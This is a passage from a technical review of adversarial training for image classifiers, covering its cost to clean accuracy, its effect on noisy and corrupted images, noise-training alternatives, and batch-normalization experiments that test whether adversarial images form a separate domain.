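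One result from *TAET* (2025), which trains on data where some classes have far fewer images than others, fits less well. Going from five steps to ten lowered clean accuracy from 78.86% to 74.25% and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 19.77% to 31.17%. The paper calls clean accuracy stable over the range of steps it tried, but a 4.6-point drop is larger than the gain from many methods in this field. Five steps of the usual size would already cover a budget of 8/255, so either the steps were smaller or the extra steps themselves lower clean accuracy on such data.

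*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) found that, on ImageNet, the robustness gained from extra steps depends strongly on how training mixes clean and adversarial images. MNIST is too easy to show how adversarial training affects clean accuracy. All four networks in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) scored above 99.4% on clean digits, even with 40 PGD steps per update, and the paper suggests that accuracy has reached its ceiling.

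### Losses that differ between classes

Adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy much more for some classes than for others. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 for ten more epochs on ten-step PGD images at a budget of 0.03, or about 7.7/255. Clean accuracy fell from 79.13% to 67.82%, while accuracy under 40-step PGD rose from 5.94% to 29.68%. The standard deviation of the error rate across the 1,000 classes rose from 15.65 to 17.78 points.

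If every class had lost the same 11.3 points, the standard deviation would not have changed, so some classes must have lost more than others. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, which adds random spread to both standard deviations, but after subtracting a rough estimate of that spread, the standard deviation still rises from about 14.7 to 16.7. The paper describes the change as a widening of an existing imbalance, which would mean that the classes that were already hard tended to lose the most. The standard deviations alone can't confirm that, because uneven losses unrelated to difficulty would also increase them.

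Faulty labels don't explain the result. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects but carry only one label, so a network might lose accuracy by naming a different object that is also in the picture. With corrected labels that allow several answers per image, accuracy still fell by 9.6 points, and its standard deviation across classes rose from 12.78 to 15.24, a slightly larger rise than with the original labels.

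The same study sorted the mistakes by what was unusual about each photograph, such as its pose, size, colour or texture. The adversarially trained networks made more errors overall but similar kinds of errors. The ratio of their error on images with unusual style or texture to their overall error was lower than the ordinary network's. This could mean that adversarial training makes a network less dependent on texture, but overall error had risen by half, so the ratio would also fall if error on those images had risen by less than half.

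## Tests on noisy and corrupted images

In principle, adversarial training protects against random noise that changes each pixel value by no more than the limit used in training, typically 8/255. The noise in the standard tests is much heavier. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changes about three quarters of an image's pixel values by more than 8/255. If adversarial training helps with noise like this, it must be for a reason other than its protection against changes within the limit.

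### Why a nearby error predicts errors under noise

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, by Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, offers a geometric reason. Take a clean image that the network labels correctly, and call every altered version that it mislabels an error. Suppose the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary at ℓ2 distance d from the image. Gaussian noise moves each pixel value independently with standard deviation σ, so its movement along any single direction also has standard deviation σ. That includes the direction leading straight to the boundary. The network mislabels the noisy image when this movement exceeds d, which happens with probability

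Φ(−d/σ).

An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 therefore puts the boundary at d = 0.233. For a 32-by-32 colour image, the noise has a typical length of σ√3072 = 5.54, about 24 times d. Almost all of the noise is in directions that bring the image no closer to the boundary, whereas an attacker makes the whole change in the direction that does. For the same reason, a small increase in d protects against long random changes. If training moves the boundary from 0.233 to 0.35, the error rate under this noise falls from 1% to about 0.02%.

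An ℓ2 budget sets a minimum for d directly, but the minimum set by an ℓ∞ budget depends on the direction to the boundary. Let w be that direction, scaled to length 1. Robustness at an ℓ∞ budget of ε then guarantees only that d is at least ε‖w‖₁. For a 32-by-32 colour image, ‖w‖₁ ranges from 1, if the label depends on a single value, to 55.4, if it depends equally on all of them. The minimum for d at a budget of 8/255 therefore ranges from 0.031 to 1.74. At σ = 0.1, a minimum of 0.031 allows an error rate of 38%, while a minimum of 1.74 allows practically no errors.

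Real networks do not have flat decision boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the half-space formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network mislabels 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images from both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lay close to the line the formula predicts. Adversarial training and training on images with Gaussian noise both increased the tolerated noise and the distance to the nearest error, though noise training had more effect on the first and adversarial training on the second. The adversarially trained network fitted the formula worst. Its errors lay farther away than its error rate under noise implied, so some of its robustness to attacks did not carry over to noise.

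The formula also fits single images only loosely. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim at any label found an error at only 0.024, labelled "indri" (a kind of lemur), so the errors that noise reveals need not be the nearest ones.

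The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality makes part of the argument exact for any classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. If the error rate among noisy copies of an image is μ, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, this distance is again 0.233. Making a network robust to small attacks on noisy images therefore requires reducing its errors under noise. But the inequality does not cover attacks on clean images. A network could make no errors near any clean image and still make many farther out, where most noisy copies lie.

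Ford and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network on four kinds of distortion. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. With pepper noise on a fifth of the pixels, its accuracy was 27.5%, against 81.4%. The brightness thresholds in its first layer remove small changes, but heavy noise pushes many pixels across them. It did better than the ordinary network only on small random warps of the digit (93.2% against 89.5%).

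Tests on noisy images can also expose defences that only seem to work. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that other researchers had already broken with better attacks. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. A defence that stops an attack by hiding the gradient doesn't remove the model's errors, so random noise can still cause them.

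### Fine detail and broad patterns

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) uses the frequencies in an image to explain why fog and low contrast behave differently from noise. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change gradually across the picture and carry its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and carry fine detail. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise has the same energy at every frequency, so a larger share of its energy is in fine detail. Blur mostly removes fine detail, while fog and low contrast mostly change the broad areas of light and dark.

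Yin and colleagues hypothesized that adversarial training and noise training both make a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding waves of different frequencies to the images, one at a time and all with the same ℓ2 norm. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained and noise-trained networks were much more accurate at high frequencies and slightly less accurate at the very lowest. When the researchers added random noise in a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the other two.

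They also trained a network behind a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail from its input images. The filter kept a 15-by-15 square of the 32-by-32 frequencies, or 22% of them. The table gives accuracy in percent on clean CIFAR-10 images and on some of the 15 corruptions they used from CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities. The noise-trained network's training images had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation drawn at random between 0 and 0.1. The adversarially trained network's scores match those of the wide network of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained at 8/255.

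| Test images | Ordinary | Low-pass filter | Noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.26 | 92.35 | 93.69 | 87.25 |
| Shot noise | 67.73 | 74.47 | 92.33 | 82.75 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.73 | 89.29 | 79.07 | 82.13 |
| Glass blur | 56.77 | 87.70 | 80.46 | 80.17 |
| Pixelation | 73.17 | 91.56 | 89.83 | 85.31 |
| Brightness | 94.93 | 89.96 | 92.44 | 87.05 |
| Low contrast | 82.25 | 69.17 | 57.03 | 77.00 |
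| Fog | 89.97 | 81.91 | 71.94 | 72.63 |
| Average of all 15 | 77.28 | 82.99 | 82.92 | 80.95 |

Like adversarial training, the filter improves accuracy on images with noise, blur and pixelation and reduces it on images with fog and altered contrast. It also lowers clean accuracy by 3.9 points, because fine detail helps to classify clean images. On ImageNet, a similar filter lowered clean accuracy from 76.23% to 70.82%. Yin and colleagues also trained ImageNet networks on images containing only fine detail, which people can hardly see, and these networks still scored above 50%. A network that learns to ignore such detail loses useful information, which fits Tsipras and colleagues' account of brittle but useful features.

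Losing fine detail probably doesn't fully explain the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training. The filter removes more than three quarters of the frequencies, yet it reduced clean accuracy by less than half of the 9 points lost to adversarial training. The filtered network is also more accurate on average across the corruptions, but it trails the adversarially trained network by 8 points on shot noise because low-frequency noise passes through the filter.

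Frequency content does not fully explain how networks cope with fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average energy as fog at each frequency. If only frequency content mattered, this network should have coped well with fog. Its accuracy was 90.90% on the mildest fog and 46.26% on the densest, against 96.06% and 74.29% for an ordinary network. Yin and colleagues suspect that networks learn to ignore fine detail far more easily than broad patterns, because photographs carry most of their information at low frequencies.

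The losses under fog and low contrast grow with severity. In the tests by Ford and colleagues, the adversarially trained network trailed an ordinary one by about 8 points on the mildest fog and contrast changes, roughly the same gap as on clean images. At the highest severity, it scored 55.29% on contrast and 44.17% on fog, while the ordinary network scored 85.66% and 76.58%. The size of the gap also depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. Averaged over severities, the one Ford and colleagues used scored 92.2% on low contrast, 10 points more than the one in the table above, so the same adversarially trained network trailed by 15 points in their comparison and by 5 in the table.

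Whether adversarial training helps or hurts overall depends on the averaging method. It raised average accuracy on the 15 corruptions by 3.7 points but worsened Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative error score from 100 to 108. This score divides a network's error on each corruption by a reference network's error, then averages the ratios. The reference here was the ordinary network instead of AlexNet. On images with altered brightness, the ordinary network mislabelled only 5% and the adversarially trained one 13%, a ratio of 2.6. On shot noise, errors fell from 32% to 17%, which is a larger change in points but a ratio of 0.53. The score therefore gives heavy weight to losses on easy corruptions, which come mostly from the general drop in clean accuracy.

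Better accuracy on corrupted images doesn't require such a drop. In the same tests, Yin and colleagues trained a network with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of ordinary image transformations, after removing its brightness and contrast changes. The network reached 96.93% on clean images and averaged 86.13% across the corruptions, the best of the networks they compared on both measures. But its accuracy on shot noise, 78.34%, was below that of the adversarially trained network.

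### The same network at different budgets

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at budgets up to 12/255 and tested them on 19 corruptions. The results for WideResNet-28-10, in percent, were:

| Test images | Ordinary | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.45 | 93.41 | 91.13 | 85.23 | 75.83 |
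| Gaussian noise | 28.42 | 85.44 | 86.26 | 80.59 | 72.50 |
| Glass blur | 34.11 | 79.06 | 81.64 | 77.81 | 69.80 |
| Brightness | 83.06 | 91.84 | 89.38 | 82.05 | 71.71 |
| Fog | 72.36 | 74.35 | 67.98 | 59.07 | 52.50 |
| Low contrast | 55.34 | 58.58 | 50.42 | 41.95 | 38.19 |
| Average of all 19 | 58.48 | 84.00 | 82.49 | 76.68 | 68.48 |

The ordinary network is a poor baseline for the apparent tripling of accuracy under Gaussian noise at a budget of 4/255. Its clean accuracy is about 10 points below that of the ordinary WideResNets of Hou and Liu and of Yin and colleagues, and it does worse than they would even on changes in brightness. Sridhar and colleagues trained it for only 50 epochs, so it never reached the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, at epoch 75, and its best version came at epoch 18. The adversarially trained networks ran for 200 epochs and reached their best version just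 after the first cut.

The paper gives two sets of clean accuracies that differ by up to 7 points. The table uses the set with 93.41% at a budget of 2/255. The other set has 88.41% at that budget, which would make the network 3 points more accurate on images with altered brightness than on clean ones, and that is hard to believe.

The ordinary network of Yin and colleagues is a fairer baseline because it has the same architecture. It averages 77.3% on the 15 corruptions that both papers tested. The networks of Sridhar and colleagues average 83.0% at a budget of 2/255, 81.4% at 4/255 and 75.8% at 8/255. Against this baseline, the gain at 2/255 is about 6 points instead of 25, and the 8/255 network loses about 1.5 points. On shot noise, the gain at 8/255 shrinks from 44 points to 14.

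This comparison across papers is rough. At 8/255, the network of Sridhar and colleagues scores 42% on low contrast, while that of Mądry and colleagues scores 77%. Differences in preprocessing could account for this, since low contrast would barely affect a network that first rescales every image to a standard contrast. Without fog and contrast, the averages are 75.9% for the ordinary network and 79.7% for the one trained at 8/255, so adversarial training at that budget appears to help only when these two corruptions are excluded.

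The weak baseline does not affect comparisons between the adversarially trained networks. Sridhar and colleagues trained ResNet-18 at budgets from 1/255 to 12/255 in steps of 1/255. Its average accuracy on corrupted images is 81.80% at 1/255, peaks at 81.97% at 2/255, and then falls to 75.46% at 8/255 and 69.37% at 12/255. The best budget varies between corruptions in the way the frequency account predicts. It is 3/255 for Gaussian noise and 4/255 for glass blur, but 1/255, the smallest tried, for fog, low contrast and brightness.

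Sridhar and colleagues trace the decline to the values that enter the network's last activation function. In networks trained at small budgets, these values are farther from zero on average, so a corruption is less likely to change their sign. They observed this pattern but did not change the values to test the explanation. The clean accuracies suggest a simpler one. The WideResNet's accuracy drops from clean to corrupted images by 9.4 points at 2/255, 8.6 at both 4/255 and 8/255, and 7.4 at 12/255. This drop shrinks by only 2 points across these budgets, while clean accuracy falls by almost 18. The smallest budget therefore provides most of the protection against corruption, and larger budgets mainly lower accuracy on clean and corrupted images alike.

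### Gains on CIFAR-10, losses on ImageNet

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether adversarial training helps with corruptions. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, by Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, reports gains on CIFAR-10-C from training with small perturbation budgets. It also reports that training at 1/255 works better than training at 8/255, which Sridhar and colleagues later found too. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested two ImageNet networks that other groups had trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Both were about 10 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet-C than ordinary networks. One was a ResNet-50 trained with a variant of adversarial training that takes less compute, and the other was a ResNet-152 with an extra denoising layer.

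| Corruption | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial | ResNet-152, ordinary | ResNet-152, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 | 35.2 |
| Defocus blur | 38.7 | 21.4 | 45.1 | 22.1 |
| Glass blur | 26.8 | 30.8 | 32.8 | 31.7 |
| Snow | 32.5 | 24.4 | 38.7 | 42.0 |
| Fog | 45.8 | 5.8 | 49.1 | 4.6 |
| Low contrast | 39.1 | 7.8 | 42.8 | 9.3 |
| Pixelation | 44.8 | 53.4 | 50.5 | 54.1 |
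| JPEG compression | 53.4 | 56.3 | 60.5 | 58.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 39.2 | 29.1 | 45.0 | 35.0 |

Fog and low contrast alone account for about half of each network's average loss, and the direction of that result fits the frequency explanation. The rest of the table fits it less well. Neither network improved on Gaussian noise, although the half-space argument and the CIFAR-10 results both predict an improvement, and both networks lost a lot of accuracy on defocus blur. Yin and colleagues found that a low-pass filter raised accuracy on ImageNet images with defocus blur from 50.23% to 58.03%, so the two networks here must have lost more than their reliance on fine detail.

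JPEG compression may explain some of the missing gain, since Rusak and colleagues tested on the published JPEG files. In Ford and colleagues' tests, a noise-trained Inception v3, an older ImageNet network, scored 57% on the heaviest Gaussian noise when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% on the published files. But compression can't explain all of it, because Rusak and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-50 scored 58% on the published Gaussian noise files, averaged over severities, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 29%.

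Adversarial training raises accuracy on corrupted images only if it shrinks the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy by more than it lowers clean accuracy. For the network of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the drop shrank by 12.7 points and clean accuracy fell by 9.0, so accuracy on corrupted images rose by 3.7 points. Rusak and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 60.5% clean accuracy, against 75.2% for an ordinary one in the same test. Its drop was only 4.6 points smaller, so its accuracy on corrupted images was 10.1 points lower.

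On CIFAR-10, whether adversarial training improves accuracy on corrupted images depends largely on the perturbation budget. At 2/255, the trained network loses about 3 points of clean accuracy relative to Yin and colleagues' ordinary network, but its drop from clean to corrupted images is 8.6 points smaller, so its accuracy on corrupted images is higher. At 8/255, the loss of clean accuracy roughly cancels the benefit of the smaller drop. A smaller budget might also raise accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images, but Rusak and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a series of budgets that would show this. The dataset probably matters too, since the drop shrank much less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and reducing the loss of clean accuracy would not by itself change that.

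Still, adversarial training can improve accuracy on some corrupted ImageNet photographs. According to Rusak and colleagues, it improved accuracy under elastic distortion and JPEG compression in Kang and colleagues' tests on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and AdvProp, which uses separate normalization layers, improves accuracy on ImageNet-C. The ResNet-50 in the table also gained 9 points on pixelation despite its lower clean accuracy.

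The norm could matter too, because only an ℓ2 budget guarantees the distance that appears in the half-space formula. Kireev and colleagues' ℓ2-trained networks did better than ordinary ones on every type of corruption, while the networks that lost a lot of accuracy on fog and contrast were all trained against ℓ∞ attacks. But most of those ℓ∞-trained networks used larger budgets or a different dataset. Sridhar and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained networks also beat their weak baseline on fog at small budgets, so the norm may matter less than the size of the budget.

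Earlier evidence for gains is weaker than it looks. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that adversarial logit pairing improved accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C. But as Rusak and colleagues note, other researchers later found that this method doesn't make networks robust to attacks. The improvement on corrupted images therefore didn't come from adversarial robustness.

### Training on random noise instead

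Someone who cares only about accuracy on corrupted images can train on images with random noise instead of adversarial examples. This is also a useful control for adversarial training, because it changes the training images without searching for the change that most increases the loss.

In Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, noise training lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points and averaged 82.92% accuracy across the corruptions. Adversarial training at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by 9.0 points and averaged 80.95%. Most of the difference comes from the perturbation budget. Sridhar and colleagues' network, trained at 2/255, has 93.4% clean accuracy and averages 83.0% on the same corruptions, both practically the same as with noise training. The noise-trained network is about 5 points better on shot noise, while the 2/255 network is about 4 points better on Gaussian blur.

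When training on noisy images, the strength of the noise matters as much as the budget does in adversarial training. Ford and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network with noise of up to σ = 0.1 and another with noise of up to σ = 0.4. On corrupted images, the network trained with weaker noise averaged 81.2% accuracy and the one trained with stronger noise averaged 74.7%, compared with 76.3% for the ordinary network. On low-contrast images, they scored 58.9% and 41.5%, while the ordinary network scored 92.2% and the adversarially trained one 77.0%. Noise training can therefore reduce accuracy on low-contrast images more than adversarial training does.

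Rusak and colleagues avoided nearly all of these losses on ImageNet. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on clean images and trained it further on batches that were half clean images and half images with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.5). Its accuracy on fog fell only from 46% to 44%, and its accuracy on low contrast stayed at 39%. Training from scratch gave worse results.

They then replaced the fixed noise with adversarial noise. A small generator network learns the noise distribution that most raises the classifier's error, within a fixed ℓ2 norm, while the classifier is trained to resist it. This is again a min-max game, but the generator must draw the noise for each pixel independently and can't adapt it to the image. During training, half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator and 20% gets noise from earlier versions, so that the classifier stays robust to them.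 The table compares the results for ResNet-50, in percent. The attack in the last column is very weak, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level.

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise | Under weak ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 18.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 28.1 |
| Adversarial noise | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 | 28.6 |
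| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 60.5 | 29.1 | 32.0 | 58.5 |

Both kinds of noise training raise ImageNet-C accuracy by 10 points or more with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and about 5 points of improvement remain when the average excludes noise corruptions. Neither comes close to adversarial training in accuracy under attack. The comparison somewhat favors noise training, because half of each of its batches was clean, and mixing in clean images tends to protect clean accuracy. Still, it shows that a network can learn to tolerate heavy random noise, even the worst kind of independent pixel noise, without losing clean accuracy. The large losses appear when the search for a harmful change can tailor it to each image and use patterns that span many pixels.

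Training on heavier noise lowers accuracy on clean images. Ford and colleagues' ImageNet network trained without noise scored 75.9% on clean test images. Networks trained from scratch with some noise on nearly every image scored 74.2% with σ up to 0.4 and 72.4% with σ up to 0.8. Accuracy on clean training images fell further, from 91.5% to 87.7% and 84.6%, so the networks trained on noise fitted their training images less closely and generalized slightly better. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on noise with σ = 0.15 generalized poorly, scoring 99.9% on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. Yang and colleagues' network similarly resisted attacks on training images far better than attacks on test images.

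### Whether the gap to noisy images narrows

Adversarial training usually narrows the gap between a single network's accuracy on clean images and its accuracy on corrupted ones, but often by lowering clean accuracy rather than raising corrupted accuracy. The table gives this gap for the CIFAR-10 results of Yin and colleagues and the ResNet-50 results of Rusak and colleagues. All figures are in percentage points.

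| Test images | Drop, ordinary | Drop, adversarial | Change in accuracy on these images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, shot noise | 28.5 | 4.5 | +15.0 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 1.3 | 0.2 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, low contrast | 14.0 | 10.3 | −5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 6.3 | 14.6 | −17.3 |
| CIFAR-10, average of 15 | 19.0 | 6.3 | +3.7 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 45.9 | 40.0 | −8.8 |
| ImageNet, average of 15 | 36.0 | 31.4 | −10.1 |

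The drop from clean to corrupted accuracy shrinks in every row except fog, but in four of those six rows the network became less accurate on the corrupted images. On the CIFAR-10 average, about 70% of the narrowing comes from lower clean accuracy and 30% from higher accuracy on corrupted images. If "gap" means the difference between two networks on the same noisy images, the last column gives it. Adversarial training helps with noise on CIFAR-10, by an amount that depends on the budget and on how good the ordinary network is. The two ImageNet networks show no gain on Gaussian noise.

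A short calculation suggests that adversarial training does not bring training images closer to noisy test images in pixel distance, which these accuracies don't measure. On a 32-by-32 colour image, an attack at 8/255 moves the image by at most 1.74 in the ℓ2 norm, while noise with σ = 0.1 moves it by about 5.54. Because the attack and the noise point in unrelated directions, the adversarial version typically lies up to √(1.74² + 5.54²) = 5.81 from a noisy copy, slightly farther than the clean original does. This calculation compares versions of a single image, and distances between whole sets of images can behave differently.

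Yin and colleagues found that attacks on an ordinary network spread roughly evenly over all frequencies, as Gaussian noise does, while attacks on an adversarially trained network concentrate at low frequencies, as photographs do. By this measure, the images a network trains on become less like Gaussian noise as the network becomes robust. Yet on CIFAR-10 its accuracy under noise is much higher than an ordinary network's. Any convergence between adversarial examples and noise would therefore have to be in the network's internal responses to the images rather than in the images themselves.

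## Measurements inside the network: are adversarial images a separate domain?

Most measurements of the network's internal responses come from batch normalization layers, which record the average and spread of the values passing through them. If adversarial images belong to a separate domain, the average and spread should differ between clean and adversarial images, and correcting for the difference should restore clean accuracy.

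### What a batch normalization layer stores

Ioffe and Szegedy designed the batch normalization layer to speed up training (*Batch Normalization*, 2015). As a network's weights change, so do the values each layer receives, and the later layers have to keep adjusting. Batch normalization holds the average and spread of those values steady. With it, an ImageNet network needed only 7% of the training steps to reach the accuracy it had achieved without it.

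For a value h in one channel, the layer computes

γ·(h − μ)/σ + β.

The statistics μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that channel over the current batch of images. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β. A batch may not be available at test time, so the layer uses running averages of μ and σ that it stored during training.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 on adversarial ones. Normalizing clean images with their own statistics gives the next layer values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but normalizing them with the adversarial statistics gives a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.66, which match neither the clean nor the adversarial statistics.

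At test time, the formula multiplies h by γ/σ and adds β − γμ/σ, so a different scale γ and shift β can undo any change in the statistics μ and σ. Training can set γ and β freely to lower the loss, but not μ and σ, which the layer measures from images.

### The two-domain hypothesis

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille proposed that clean and adversarial images come from different domains. They trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 16/255, using an attack that pushes each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class. Training on both clean and adversarial images gave much less robustness than training on adversarial images alone. They suspected that mixed batches produce statistics that suit neither kind of image, so they gave each kind its own batch normalization layers and shared all the other weights. They also tried group normalization,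 which computes its statistics from each image separately. The table gives accuracy in percent, with dashes where the paper has no figure.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9 | – |
| Adversarial images only | 62.3 | 39.2 |
| Mixed, shared batch normalization | – | 20.9 |
| Mixed, separate layers, adversarial branch | 64.4 | 38.3 |
| Mixed, separate layers, clean branch | 79.3 | – |
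| Mixed, group normalization | 67.5 | 39.0 |

Separate normalization layers for clean and adversarial images restored nearly all the robustness. Xie and Yuille also plotted the stored statistics of 20 channels and found clear differences between the branches, with larger means and variances for adversarial images. Group normalization is useful because it needs no choice of branch. The network that uses it is as robust as the one trained only on adversarial images and 5 points more accurate on clean images. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from keeping the statistics separate without a group-normalized network trained only on adversarial images for comparison.

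*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* applies the two-domain hypothesis to clean accuracy. EfficientNet-B3 lost 3.5 points when it trained only on adversarial images, made with five PGD steps at 4/255. It recovered 3.3 of those points when it trained on adversarial images for the first 175 epochs and on clean images after that, and the larger EfficientNet-B7 ended 0.3 points above ordinary training. This recovery fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it well, because training on clean images would also teach the network any useful features that adversarial training had suppressed.

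The paper's main method, AdvProp, trains on both clean and adversarial images. For each clean batch, the algorithm creates adversarial images by attacking the network through the adversarial normalization layers. It then passes each kind of image through its own normalization layers and updates the shared weights to lower the sum of the two losses. The table compares the clean ImageNet accuracy (in percent) of AdvProp and mixed training with a single set of normalization layers, all at a perturbation size of 4/255.

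| Network | Ordinary | Mixed, shared normalization | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 73.5 | 77.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3 | 77.9 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.2 |

For the ResNets, using separate layers turns a loss in accuracy into a small gain. For EfficientNet-B7, mixed training with shared layers already beats ordinary training, and separating them adds only 0.1 points. The paper suggests that large networks can learn one representation for both domains. Separate layers make a bigger difference on ImageNet-C, where EfficientNet-B7's relative error score (lower is better) falls from 59.4 with ordinary training to 56.0 with shared layers and 52.9 with separate layers (AdvProp).

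AdvProp uses only the clean branch at test time, and that branch is never attacked in training. Zhang and colleagues tested both branches of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The clean branch scored 94.91% on clean images and 0.10% under AutoAttack. The adversarial branch, which shares every weight outside the normalization layers, scored 82.77% and 46.19%. The 12-point difference on clean images is about as large as the loss in clean accuracy that Hou and Liu found for the same architecture and perturbation size. AdvProp therefore shows that adversarial images can help a network learn, but the classifier used at test time is not robust.

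The adversarial branch of AdvProp's EfficientNet-B3 leads to the same conclusion. It scores 78.6% on clean images, barely more than the 78.2% of the network trained on adversarial images alone. The paper treats the difference between the two branches' accuracy on clean images as a measure of the distance between the domains. This difference shrinks from 3.4 points for the smallest EfficientNet to 1.9 for B7. But the branches also differ in their learned scale and shift, so the difference could equally reflect accuracy lost by using settings that resist attacks.

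### Separating the statistics from the scale and shift

Giving clean and adversarial images separate batch normalization layers combines three changes that *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) distinguishes: separate statistics during training, separate statistics at test time, and separate scales and shifts. The two-domain hypothesis, as Xie and Yuille state it, concerns the statistics.

Zhang and colleagues first trained a network on adversarial images alone but normalized them with statistics from clean images, which were used only to compute those statistics. The network was about as accurate and robust as one from normal adversarial training. They then swapped the statistics in mixed training with two branches, at 16/255. The branch that trained on adversarial images had 59.56% clean accuracy and 22.40% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 61.84% and 22.51% without the swap.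 A network with one shared set of layers scored 93.70% and 0.48%. If adversarial training works with either clean or adversarial statistics, it is hard to see why a blend of the two would ruin it.

Next, they separated only the statistics or only the scale and shift. The accuracies are in percent, and "AA" stands for AutoAttack. (The paper's two figures for the fully separate adversarial branch under AutoAttack at 16/255, 22.51% and 23.14%, differ too little to matter.)

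| What the branches keep separate | Clean, 8/255 | AA, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AA, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.06 | 7.03 | 93.70 | 0.48 |
| Both, adversarial branch | 82.77 | 46.19 | 61.84 | 23.14 |
| Both, clean branch | 94.91 | 0.10 | 94.18 | 0.00 |
| Scale and shift, adversarial branch | 81.86 | 44.63 | 60.02 | 23.43 |
| Scale and shift, clean branch | 94.74 | 0.04 | 94.30 | 0.00 |
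| Statistics, adversarial branch | 85.49 | 42.96 | 55.91 | 10.64 |
| Statistics, clean branch | 89.22 | 42.95 | 86.35 | 0.00 |

At both budgets, a network with separate scales and shifts behaves like one with fully separate layers, even though its statistics come from mixed batches. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) found the same. In that paper, a network with shared statistics but separate scales and shifts matched AdvProp's robust accuracy.

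The statistics still matter at 8/255. Separating only the statistics raises the clean branch's AutoAttack accuracy from about 7% to 42.95% without lowering its accuracy on clean images, which is 89.22%. Both scores come from a single setting, so nobody has to know which images are adversarial. This result is the table's strongest support for the two-domain hypothesis, though Zhang and colleagues report one figure per set-up and the benefit largely disappears at 16/255. Even at 8/255, the branch is more than 5 points less accurate on clean images than the non-robust branch with its own scale and shift.

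Other kinds of normalization provide another check because they compute statistics within each image and so never mix the two domains. In Zhang and colleagues' tests at 16/255, ResNets with a single scale and shift scored 14.50% under AutoAttack with group normalization and 11.80% with layer normalization, compared with 0.48% with batch normalization. This supports Xie and Yuille's suspicion of mixed batches. But a ResNet with instance normalization scored only 1.20%, and a vision transformer, which uses layer normalization, scored 1.84%, even though neither mixed statistics between domains. Separate scales and shifts raised AutoAttack accuracy to between 12% and 18% in all four networks without batch normalization.

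### How far apart the two kinds of image are

Zhang and colleagues argue that Xie and Yuille's plot of stored statistics is flawed. Each branch has its own scale and shift in every layer, and these change the values passed to later layers. The two branches' statistics would therefore differ even if both received the same images.

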